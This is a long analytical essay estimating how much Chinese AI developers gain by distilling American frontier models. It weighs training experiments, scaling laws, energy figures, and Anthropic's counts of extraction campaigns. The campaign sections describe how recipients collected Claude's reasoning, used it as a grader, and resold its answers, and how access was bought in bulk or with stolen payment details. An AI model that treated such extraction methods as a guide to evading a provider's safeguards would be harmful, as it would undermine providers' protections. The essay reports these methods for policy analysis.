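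To get the 1,000 examples, Muennighoff and colleagues collected Gemini's answers to about 59,000 questions, then filtered them for quality, difficulty and variety. Models trained on a random 1,000, or on 1,000 chosen by only one of these criteria, did much worse, with AIME scores around 30 percent lower on average. Training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000. A recipient following this method would therefore request about 59 answers for every one it kept, unless it could recognise the useful questions in advance.

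The researchers checked the 1,000 answers and found that only 53.6 percent were correct. The student improved anyway, so it was probably learning how to work through a problem more than facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws a related conclusion, that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained weights. If so, the teacher's outputs bring out an ability that came from pre-training someone else paid for.

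Results with another small dataset, Bespoke-Stratos, fit this explanation. It contains 17,000 examples, mostly distilled from R1. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on it scored 63.3 percent on AIME 2024, but a 7-billion-parameter student scored only 14.3 percent. Apparently, the examples triggered abilities the models already had, and the smaller model had fewer of them.

More examples still help. At 32 billion parameters, AIME scores were 50.0 with 1,000 examples, 63.3 with 17,000 and 72.6 with 800,000. About half of the total improvement came with the first 1,000 examples, but the comparison is rough because the teachers and the training differed. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around four billion tokens, or about 5,000 for each of the 800,000 examples. Those tokens would cost $40,000 at the price Sacra lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5, $10 per million output tokens. The largest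 reported copying campaigns may have collected far more text.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, made a much larger search for the best training examples. Their successive 7-billion-parameter students show how much a small model benefits from more text:

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 |
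| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 |

The number of examples grew by only a fifth in the last row, so quantity doesn't explain the result. Guha and colleagues had also changed how they chose questions and which model answered them. They found that taking questions from a few good sources worked better than using a wide mixture, and that collecting several answers to the same question was a useful way to enlarge the set. Removing answers that looked wrong made no significant difference, which matches what happened with s1.

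They also found that the best model is not always the best teacher. Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored lower than R1 on the tests they cared about, yet students learned more from its answers. In a follow-up, however, Muennighoff and colleagues got a better student when they replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also describes this follow-up. A recipient has to test teachers to find which one suits its student.

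This weakens the case that a rival needs a closed frontier model. Anyone can download QwQ-32B and generate text with it, paying only for the computing, so in mathematics, science and programming the best lawful alternative may be as good as the model a rival wants to copy. OpenThoughts did not cover long tasks with tools, where Nathan Lambert thought closed models had the larger advantage.

The search took more than 1,000 experiments, each with 31,600 examples. Counting repeats, that is over 30 million training examples, about 26 times as many as in the final set. Guha and colleagues describe such searches as too expensive for many researchers. Because they published their recipe, others can skip much of the search in these subjects, but a recipient distilling a new kind of ability would have to do its own search.

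### Who pays for the teacher

In all these experiments someone had already built the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, examined what happens when its cost counts too. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and used the results to predict how good a student will be. Their measure is cross-entropy, which is the average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. In simplified form, the law is

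L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

Here L_S is the student's cross-entropy, L_T the teacher's, N_S the student's number of parameters, and D_S the number of tokens it is trained on. The other letters are constants fitted to the experiments, except g, which depends on how strong the teacher is compared with the student. The term in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more text, so the student's cross-entropy approaches the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect L_S only through L_T.

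A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. If the teacher is too strong, the student can no longer follow its predictions closely enough to benefit, and the student's results get worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. It may partly explain why QwQ-32B taught small students better than R1 did, although OpenThoughts measured something different.

The computing adds up roughly as follows, with N_T for the teacher's parameters and D_T for the tokens it trained on:

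operations ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher to produce its predictions, and the third is for training the teacher. In an invented example, a student with 7 billion parameters learns from 140 billion tokens, and its teacher has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 5.9 × 10²¹ operations, producing the teacher's predictions takes 2.0 × 10²², and training the teacher takes 5.9 × 10²³. Training the teacher accounts for 96 percent of the total, and training the student for 1 percent.

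Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always gives a better model than distillation for the same total computing if the developer wants only one student and the total counts training the teacher, running it, and training the student. Distillation gives a better model only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a certain amount of student training. Ordinary training catches up with enough data or computing, though it needs more to do so for larger students.

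Distillation looks efficient for a developer copying a rival's model because the rival has already trained the teacher model. But the two companies together may have used more computing than a developer that trained the small model directly.

The law applies to distillation during pre-training that uses the teacher's full probabilities, so an outsider with only text can't follow the method exactly. At $10 per million output tokens, buying as much text as DeepSeek-V3 trained on would also cost $148 million, about 28 times as much as the computing for V3's pre-training. Purchased outputs make financial sense in post-training, where a few billion tokens can improve a model substantially.

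In *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the same distinction in electricity use. (Katherine Lambert is not the Nathan Lambert of Interconnects.) They trained three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on one H100 GPU. Some students learned from existing datasets, and others from answers that a teacher, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, wrote to the same questions. Generating those answers took 10.6 kilowatt-hours. In the table, quality is the student's score as a fraction of the teacher's, averaged over five tests, and energy without the teacher is the total minus those 10.6 kilowatt-hours.

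| Student | Existing data: energy, quality | Teacher's answers: total energy | Energy without the teacher | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.00 kWh, 0.69 | 16.65 kWh | 6.05 kWh | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 19.50 kWh, 0.90 | 28.25 kWh | 17.65 kWh | 0.79 |
| 13 billion | 34.60 kWh, 0.99 | 40.70 kWh | 30.10 kWh | 0.85 |

Distillation used 18 to 138 percent more energy when the teacher's work was included. The students alone used 9 to 14 percent less, because they stopped improving after fewer steps, but at the two larger sizes the resulting models were clearly worse.

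Reusing the teacher's answers spreads the energy spent on the teacher over several students. Lambert and Luccioni calculate how many students it takes to break even by dividing the energy spent on the teacher by the energy saved on each student. The result is about eleven students for the smallest model (10.6 / (6.30 − 5.35)), about six for the middle size, and between two and three for the largest. A developer that trains many experimental versions on the same answers could easily reach those numbers.

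The drop in quality is weaker evidence about copying than it seems, because one of the existing datasets, OpenR1-Math-220k, consists of solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The students without a teacher had therefore still learned partly from R1, a stronger teacher whose energy use the study did not count. The experiment is good evidence that the teacher's work can account for most of the total energy use, but it doesn't test how much a frontier model's answers improve a student.

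### From student scores to a several-fold saving

Turning such results into a single estimate of the saving requires several more assumptions. Epoch AI tried in April 2026, to find out whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing could keep up. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation narrows such a gap several-fold but does not close it.

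Training on R1's outputs cut the pre-training compute that DeepSeek's student models needed for a given score by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Epoch AI itself distrusts a result that varies so much with the test, and DeepSeek's scores show why. The 1.5-billion-parameter student is clearly not as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4o, yet it beat GPT-4o on MATH-500 by 83.9 to 74.6 percent, while losing on GPQA Diamond by 33.8 to 49.9 percent.

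Higher running costs offset part of the gain, because students that imitate R1 also learn to reason at length. On a set of contest problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's entire responses averaged 711. The students reach a given score with less pre-training partly because they do more computing on each question.

Epoch AI uses Olmo 3 to examine a broader range of abilities. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Since distillation was only one part of the process, Epoch AI treats six-fold as an upper limit on its contribution. That holds only if the competing models had not used distillation themselves, and many had. Alibaba, for instance, started Qwen3's reasoning training on answers from QwQ-32B. If both sides benefited from other models' text, the comparison is a poor measure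 of the total benefit. The six-fold figure also leaves out the considerable computing used to produce Olmo 3's synthetic data.

The remaining evidence comes from OpenAI's "mini" models. Epoch AI estimates from their speed that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But people comparing answers to everyday questions may not notice a difference that matters on hard ones, and Epoch AI notes that the mini models do worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of knowledge. OpenAI also has the weights of the larger models, so its results show what distillation can do with full access.

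The step from these examples to the ten-fold gap is the weakest, because the examples concern the compute used to train a finished model, while the gap concerns whole budgets. At the three companies whose spending Denain and Wu analysed, final training runs took about 10 to 23 percent of development compute. If they take 20 percent and distillation cuts their compute by three quarters, total development compute falls by 15 percent, which hardly affects a ten-fold gap.

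To cut its whole budget several-fold, a developer would need experiments to become cheaper by a similar factor. That is possible, since a developer aiming for a smaller final model can also run smaller experiments, and a teacher's answers can replace some research into how to train reasoning. But distillation also requires its own experiments, as the OpenThoughts search shows. The leaders also distil from their own models, with full access to the probabilities, so some of the gain doesn't narrow the gap. A several-fold saving seems plausible for reaching a given score in mathematics or programming, but is probably too high an estimate for a developer's whole budget.

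### Where imitation fails

Early experiments suggested that imitating a stronger model added almost no capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on a commercial chatbot's answers. According to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies*, increasing the training text from 25 million to 150 million tokens brought essentially no improvement in general knowledge, programming or school mathematics. The model mostly learned the chatbot's style and tone.

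The later successes trained students on step-by-step reasoning from R1, QwQ and an early version of Gemini, while the 2023 students were trained on finished answers. Guha and colleagues credit the visible reasoning with making it possible to train small reasoning models on larger ones. Base models had also improved greatly in the meantime. The 2023 result may therefore still apply to a recipient that gets only final answers, and a developer that hides or summarizes its model's reasoning reduces what others can learn from it.

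Training a model on another model's answers can make it worse. In experiments from 2026, researchers trained several open models on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests. The trained models mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions and following instructions, but some did much worse on mathematics problems that need long reasoning. This happened to Qwen models even when the replies came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both stronger models.

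This most likely happened because the students had adopted a way of reasoning they weren't good at. A small amount of further training on replies that a student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its ability, so a developer who noticed the damage could repair it easily. The damage came from training on general chat, whereas training on carefully chosen worked problems like those in s1 improved performance. When Alibaba added a later round of fine-tuning to Qwen3, it had the model itself write the reasoning examples to avoid reducing its performance.

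It is less clear how well students handle unfamiliar tasks. The survey cites *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which models trained by imitation did up to 79.5 percent worse on tasks unlike their training, while models trained by reinforcement learning improved by 3.5 to 11 percent. OpenThoughts offers a counterexample, using tests that Guha and colleagues set aside until they had finished designing the training set. On one of these, a mathematics contest from February 2025, their student scored 42.7 percent, up from 2.0 for the model it started from. But on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, the score fell from 12.7 to 10.2 percent. Students can evidently apply what they have learned to new problems of a similar kind, but learning mathematical reasoning from a teacher doesn't give them knowledge of other fields.

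### Why reinforcement learning cannot be copied from text

DeepSeek left reinforcement learning out of its students' training to show what imitation alone could do, but expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially. Alibaba's results support that. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 67.6 percent. It raised the largest Qwen3 model's score from 70.1 to 85.1 percent in only 170 steps, with 3,995 problems.

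The method needs the student's own attempts. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training then compares each reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one answer out of four is correct, its A is 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The model learns which of its present habits lead to success or failure. A rival's transcript can give it a correct solution, but doesn't identify the mistakes the model itself tends to make.

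Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. That is more than six times the number of examples in the students' training set.

A recipient can't buy these reinforcement learning attempts from the originator, but it can use the originator's model to write new problems or judge answers that a simple program can't check. Both tasks need only the model's text outputs, which can therefore replace some of the human effort in reinforcement learning. Alibaba used one of its own older models as a judge in this way for Qwen3.

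Defenders of distillation's importance can reasonably reply that imitation gives reinforcement learning a better start. If all of the student's answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward, and the student learns nothing from them. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the student gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It completes the whole task in 1.2 percent of attempts, so only about 17 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. If imitation raises the success rate per step to 90 percent, the student completes the task in 12 percent of attempts, and about 87 percent of groups contain a success. The same amount of computing then produces about five times as many useful groups.

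The value of training a model on examples before reinforcement learning depends on the base model and the task. DeepSeek-V3's base model already solved 15.6 percent of AIME problems, so R1-Zero, which was trained from it, could learn without examples to imitate and reached 77.9 percent. R1, which began with several thousand examples and had more training stages, reached 79.8 percent. The examples and extra stages mainly made R1's answers easier to read and improved its instruction following, raising that score from 46.6 to 83.3 percent. Alibaba kept the initial imitation stage short in Qwen3 to avoid limiting what the model could learn afterwards.

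A better start should therefore save the most on long tasks with tools, where a base model rarely succeeds by chance. The published experiments offer the least evidence about these tasks. None of the experiments compares the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning needed to train the same agent to the same level with and without a rival's transcripts.

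## Reported copying campaigns and the models that followed

For long tasks with tools, most of the evidence comes from companies that caught rivals collecting their models' outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported such campaigns in 2026, and Anthropic published the number of requests by company. Those counts show how much a recipient took, but estimating what it saved also requires knowing what it did with the outputs, what they cost, and how good its next model would have been without them.

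### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic named companies on three occasions. It named three in a February blog post and Alibaba in a June letter to US senators and White House officials, which Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The September figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The last column below gives each count divided by the number of days it covers.

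| Disclosed | Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | |
| February | Moonshot AI | not given | over 3.4 million | |
| February | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
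| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These rows can't be meaningfully added up, because both of Alibaba's figures include the five weeks from May 1 to June 5, and the other periods range from two weeks to three months. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, but that covers only the February and June disclosures. SCSP warns that the counts are the provider's allegations, are lower bounds, and cover different periods. Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's covers a shorter period, in which it sent more than three times as many requests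 per day.

The counts leave out some copying. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A count of a company's own requests to Claude doesn't include such purchases or requests to other American models.

OpenAI and Google published less detail. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google counted over 100,000 prompts in one campaign aimed at its model's reasoning but did not name the company behind it, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In July, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether the latest Chinese models had learned from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

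### What the recipients did with the outputs

Developers can use exchanges with a rival's model for more than training examples, and each use replaces a different cost. CNAS distinguishes four uses of a rival's outputs: new training text, worked reasoning to imitate, data cleaning, and grading the answers of the model in training. Anthropic's September report adds engineering help and describes two cases in which the recipients passed Claude's answers on to their own customers.

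Alibaba's campaign comes closest to the laboratory experiments. It collected Claude's reasoning on software engineering, tool use and long tasks and turned it into examples for supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic says these examples helped train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

Z.ai sent Claude more than 3 million requests in ten days in June, mostly to clean up reasoning that Z.ai had already collected. The number of new examples was therefore far smaller than the number of requests. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert describes this as typical, saying that developers use many tokens to process existing data and end up with a few good tokens. Several models can do this work, so a developer that lost access to Claude could replace it fairly easily.

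Grading answers for reinforcement learning takes many requests. DeepSeek's first campaign included tasks in which Claude scored answers against a list of criteria, and those scores could serve as rewards. Even if all 150,000 exchanges had been used for grading, they would have covered only 3 percent of the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's training run. Lambert similarly thought the campaign would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The 12.1 million exchanges in July would have been enough to grade the answers in two such runs, although DeepSeek didn't use all of them for training.

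Recipients also had Claude write material for reinforcement learning. Z.ai used Claude to write tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi used it to reconstruct programmers' working environments from records of their sessions, and to write both sides of conversations between a programmer and a model. American developers pay outside firms for much of this work, so these requests probably saved the recipients more on contractors than on computing.

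Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Customers got better answers this way, but only the saved exchanges could improve a later model.

The engineering help is hardest to classify. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and research model design, and SenseTime had it write a data pipeline and monitor training runs. Any good coding assistant saves staff time, so only Claude's advantage over the best assistant these companies could lawfully use counts toward the saving.

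### What the outputs would cost at list price

Anthropic counted exchanges but did not publish the number of tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated the size of the February campaigns. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

Alibaba targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Anthropic's top general models in the first half of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), and is 40 percent cheaper than Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Those figures imply a price of about $25 per million for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cost the same, the outputs Alibaba obtained from them had a list price of $38 million to $94 million.

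The table applies the same assumptions to the other companies and sets each result beside something the company spent or raised.

| Company | Exchanges | Tokens | List price | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | $38–94 million | roughly $25 million for the final training run of Qwen3-Max |
| Moonshot | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion | $6–14 million | $2 billion funding round |
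| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | $3–8 million | $141 million a year for development compute |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 121 to 303 billion | $3–8 million | $5.6 million for V3's final training run |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | $1–2 million | $216 million a year for development compute |

The amounts for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the listing documents that Epoch AI analysed, and Fortune reports Moonshot's funding round. Alibaba doesn't publish a budget for Qwen, so the $25 million is an extrapolation that applies DeepSeek's cost per operation to Epoch AI's speculative estimate that Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

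These prices are probably upper limits. They count every token as output, but when a model uses tools, much of the exchange is text the customer sends, which costs less. Requests to grade or clean something can also be short. The recipients often paid less than the list price, too. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk, and Anthropic says stolen payment details financed some of the access.

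Lambert's token counts may be too high. Epoch AI thought MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens, or 7,700 per exchange. The three US agencies put the total for six companies at "billions of tokens". If they meant less than a trillion and included Alibaba's 2026 campaign, that campaign's exchanges averaged at most 6,600 tokens and would have cost no more than $25 million in total at list price.

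Even at full price, the outputs would have cost MiniMax 2 to 6 percent of a year's development compute budget and Z.ai no more than 1 percent. Both budgets are from 2024 and 2025 and have probably grown since. The cost of acquiring the outputs therefore hardly affects these companies' saving, which depends almost entirely on how much other work the outputs replaced.

A dollar price also understates what the outputs are worth to a company that cannot buy enough chips. Export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can get. Lambert argues that some of these developers have more funding than they can spend on computing, and that buying a model's outputs is one of their few ways to use another company's computing. For such a developer, $5 million of Claude's text could be more useful than another $5 million in cash.

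A developer can use only a limited amount of text directly, though. Olmo 3's dataset for supervised fine-tuning held 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers 200 billion reasonable. Even the lower estimate for Alibaba is over seven times the latter figure. Alibaba must have discarded most of the text, used it for intermediate work, or put it into earlier stages of training.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

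If copying saves a great deal, one might expect the companies that do it to catch up. SCSP followed the distance between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Its approximate readings, together with a later comparison of two models, are:

| Date | American lead, in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
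| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| July 2026 (Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3) | 5 |

The timing fits poorly with the idea that distillation explains most of the catching up. The lead shrank fastest before January 2025, and the three US agencies date the earliest campaign they describe to "at least" late 2024. The lead grew again during 2025, while Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were joining the copying. But the earliest campaign may have begun before late 2024, and other early copying may have gone unnoticed. The smaller changes in the lead are also weak evidence, because a single model's score is uncertain by two or three points either way.

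According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference over that period was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month lag is shorter than the seven-month average for Chinese models since 2023, but the two figures compare different groups of models.

A lag in months doesn't show how much a developer saved by copying. A company that stays seven months behind might be spending half as much as independent work would cost, or just as much. Epoch AI attributes the steady lag to a gap in computing power between the two countries that probably hasn't changed much, an explanation that doesn't involve distillation.

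### DeepSeek-R1 and the agencies' list of teachers

Training compute is a more direct measure. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released a few months earlier, took ten times as many. If copying explained the whole difference, it would have saved DeepSeek 90 percent of the training compute.

The estimate for o1 is speculative, and it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and spent little on post-training. Even if the tenfold difference is correct, it is weak evidence of copying, because Epoch AI's data include an equally large difference between two American companies.

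| Model | Developer | First released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

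Anthropic used about a tenth as much computing power as xAI and got a slightly better model than xAI's in the same month. OpenAI later matched DeepSeek's R1 with about as much computing power as DeepSeek did. Differences in design, data and skill can evidently produce a tenfold gap in the computing power needed for similar models.

The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names the models DeepSeek learned from, but it doesn't settle how much DeepSeek gained from them. The few listed models old enough to have influenced the original R1, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, don't work through long reasoning before they answer. Lambert recalls that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning. The obvious source of that reasoning would be o1, which the agencies don't list.

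More models were available to distill for later versions. By the time DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were out. The update scored 141.8 on the index, 2.4 points more than the original, but the error ranges overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also on the list, came out on September 29, 2025, after the period in which the agencies say DeepSeek used it, which ended in mid-2025. It could have helped only with versions of V3 from that autumn on. One of them, V3.2, scored six points more than V3.1 had in August, but DeepSeek's own research had also advanced in those months.

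### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and within a week the White House accused the company of copying Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). In September, the three agencies repeated the accusation, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

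The two models are close. K3 scored 57 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index of useful tasks, against 60 for Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them, as scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Copying Fable 5 can't have saved Moonshot much of the cost of pre-training K3. Fable 5 came out in June, at most about six weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Pre-training most likely began well before June, because K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the largest open-weight model at its release. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5's outputs only near the end of K3's development, in post-training.

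Moonshot had access to other Claude models for longer. In the ten-day sample Anthropic describes, the vast majority of Moonshot's forwarded requests went to Opus models. K3 beat Opus 4.8, the best of these at the time, on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, but a model that outscores its teacher on most of them has probably learned a good deal by other means, such as reinforcement learning.

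K3's strength has other possible explanations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who made the accusation, also alleged that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If so, some of the apparent saving was computing that outsiders hadn't counted. Moonshot had also changed how the layers of its models pass information to one another. In its own earlier experiments, the new design matched the standard design's performance with 20 percent less training compute.

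K3's weaknesses may be better evidence of which models it was trained on. British and American government institutes tested how well models turn software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent and K3 scored 32.2 percent, a much wider gap than on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the gap exists because Claude's safeguards block advanced requests of this kind, so a dataset made from Claude's answers would contain few examples. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that Moonshot concentrated on skills its customers pay for.

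Evidence from other Chinese models is mixed. In an April memorandum, the White House argued that distilled models merely appear comparable, and only on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this no longer held consistently, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. But its successor, GLM-5.2, scored only 24.4 percent in the institutes' test, below K3.

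K3's price is a poor guide to what it cost to develop. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens and Anthropic charges $50 for Fable, but those prices reflect running costs and profit margins as well as development.

In January 2026, some users noticed that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. This is reasonable evidence that Moonshot's training data contained text from Claude, but it doesn't show how much or whether Moonshot collected it on purpose. People often post chatbot answers online, where Moonshot could have picked them up by accident. A few thousand examples might be enough to teach a model the wrong name, and that many would save a developer almost nothing.

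### The experiment that would measure the saving

CNAS argues that comparisons between finished models cannot isolate the effect of distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce that pattern, because science and programming skills may be easier to extract from a teacher model. But a company with limited computing power that focused on commercially useful skills would produce the same pattern without copying anyone.

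The direct test would be to train a Chinese developer's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that analysts don't have the starting model, the developer's own training data, or the distilled data, whose traces are scattered across many American providers. The training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and more than $1 billion by 2027 if Epoch AI's projection is right. The result might also go out of date quickly, because using a rival's model to grade tasks that take 10,000 tokens is likely to have a different effect from using it to grade tasks that take 10 million.

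Even this experiment would measure only the gain in ability. Suppose the model with distilled data scored 158 and the other 155. To find the saving, the developer would have to keep improving the second model by lawful means until it also reached 158, and then add up the extra cost. That cost would depend on the method used, since hiring experts, buying chips and distilling from an open-weight model cost very different amounts.

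The companies that Anthropic accuses already have all the necessary data. They probably run small versions of this comparison routinely, because a developer needs to know whether a dataset helps before using it in a large training run. Outsiders have less data. CNAS recommends running more controlled experiments on smaller models, systematically collecting what Chinese developers say among themselves, and researching prices on the market for resold access.

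### Core or supplement

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claims. They call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that it significantly shortens development and reduces spending, but they give no figure for either. They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is good evidence that the companies wanted the outputs, but not of how much worse the companies' models would have been without them.

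CNAS makes the same inference more carefully, arguing that these are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, so their persistence would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't paying off. This is a persuasive argument that distillation helps, but it doesn't show whether the benefit is modest or decisive. For MiniMax and Z.ai, the outputs cost at most a few percent of a year's spending on development compute, so buying them would make sense even if they saved only a tenth of the budget.

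CNAS also notes that China has few firms selling expert-written data and training environments, which suggests that its developers get such material from American models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees but argues that they don't need to, because China has plenty of experts who could write the same material. On this view, distillation saves money and some time, but losing it would not stop anyone. Beren adds that a shortage of starting examples seldom holds reinforcement learning back, and that developers struggle more with building varied tasks and keeping the model from cheating on them.

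Anthropic argues that the rapid advances of Chinese developers depend "in significant part" on American models. In its own research, training on fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected significantly improved tool use, programming and reasoning. This is the most relevant experiment anyone has mentioned, because the teacher was a current frontier model, but Anthropic has not published its size or which student model it trained. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports the export controls that the argument would justify.

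Lambert thinks that MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough examples in their first campaigns to improve their post-training meaningfully. He still doubts that distillation is crucial, or that its effect translates easily into months gained. He wrote this in February, before Alibaba's campaign, which was about twelve times the size of MiniMax's. The larger numbers weaken his point about scale, particularly for DeepSeek, but not his main reason, which is that a developer has to do its own reinforcement learning however many examples it has.

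Toner (2026) came to a similar conclusion in April in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason Chinese companies follow so quickly, and that several other factors were at least as important. These include legitimate factors, such as the ability of Chinese researchers, and illegitimate ones, such as intrusions and insiders who take trade secrets.

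The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* summarises the response of China's Ministry of Commerce, which denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is common practice in both countries. The second argument is true, but it is in tension with the denial.

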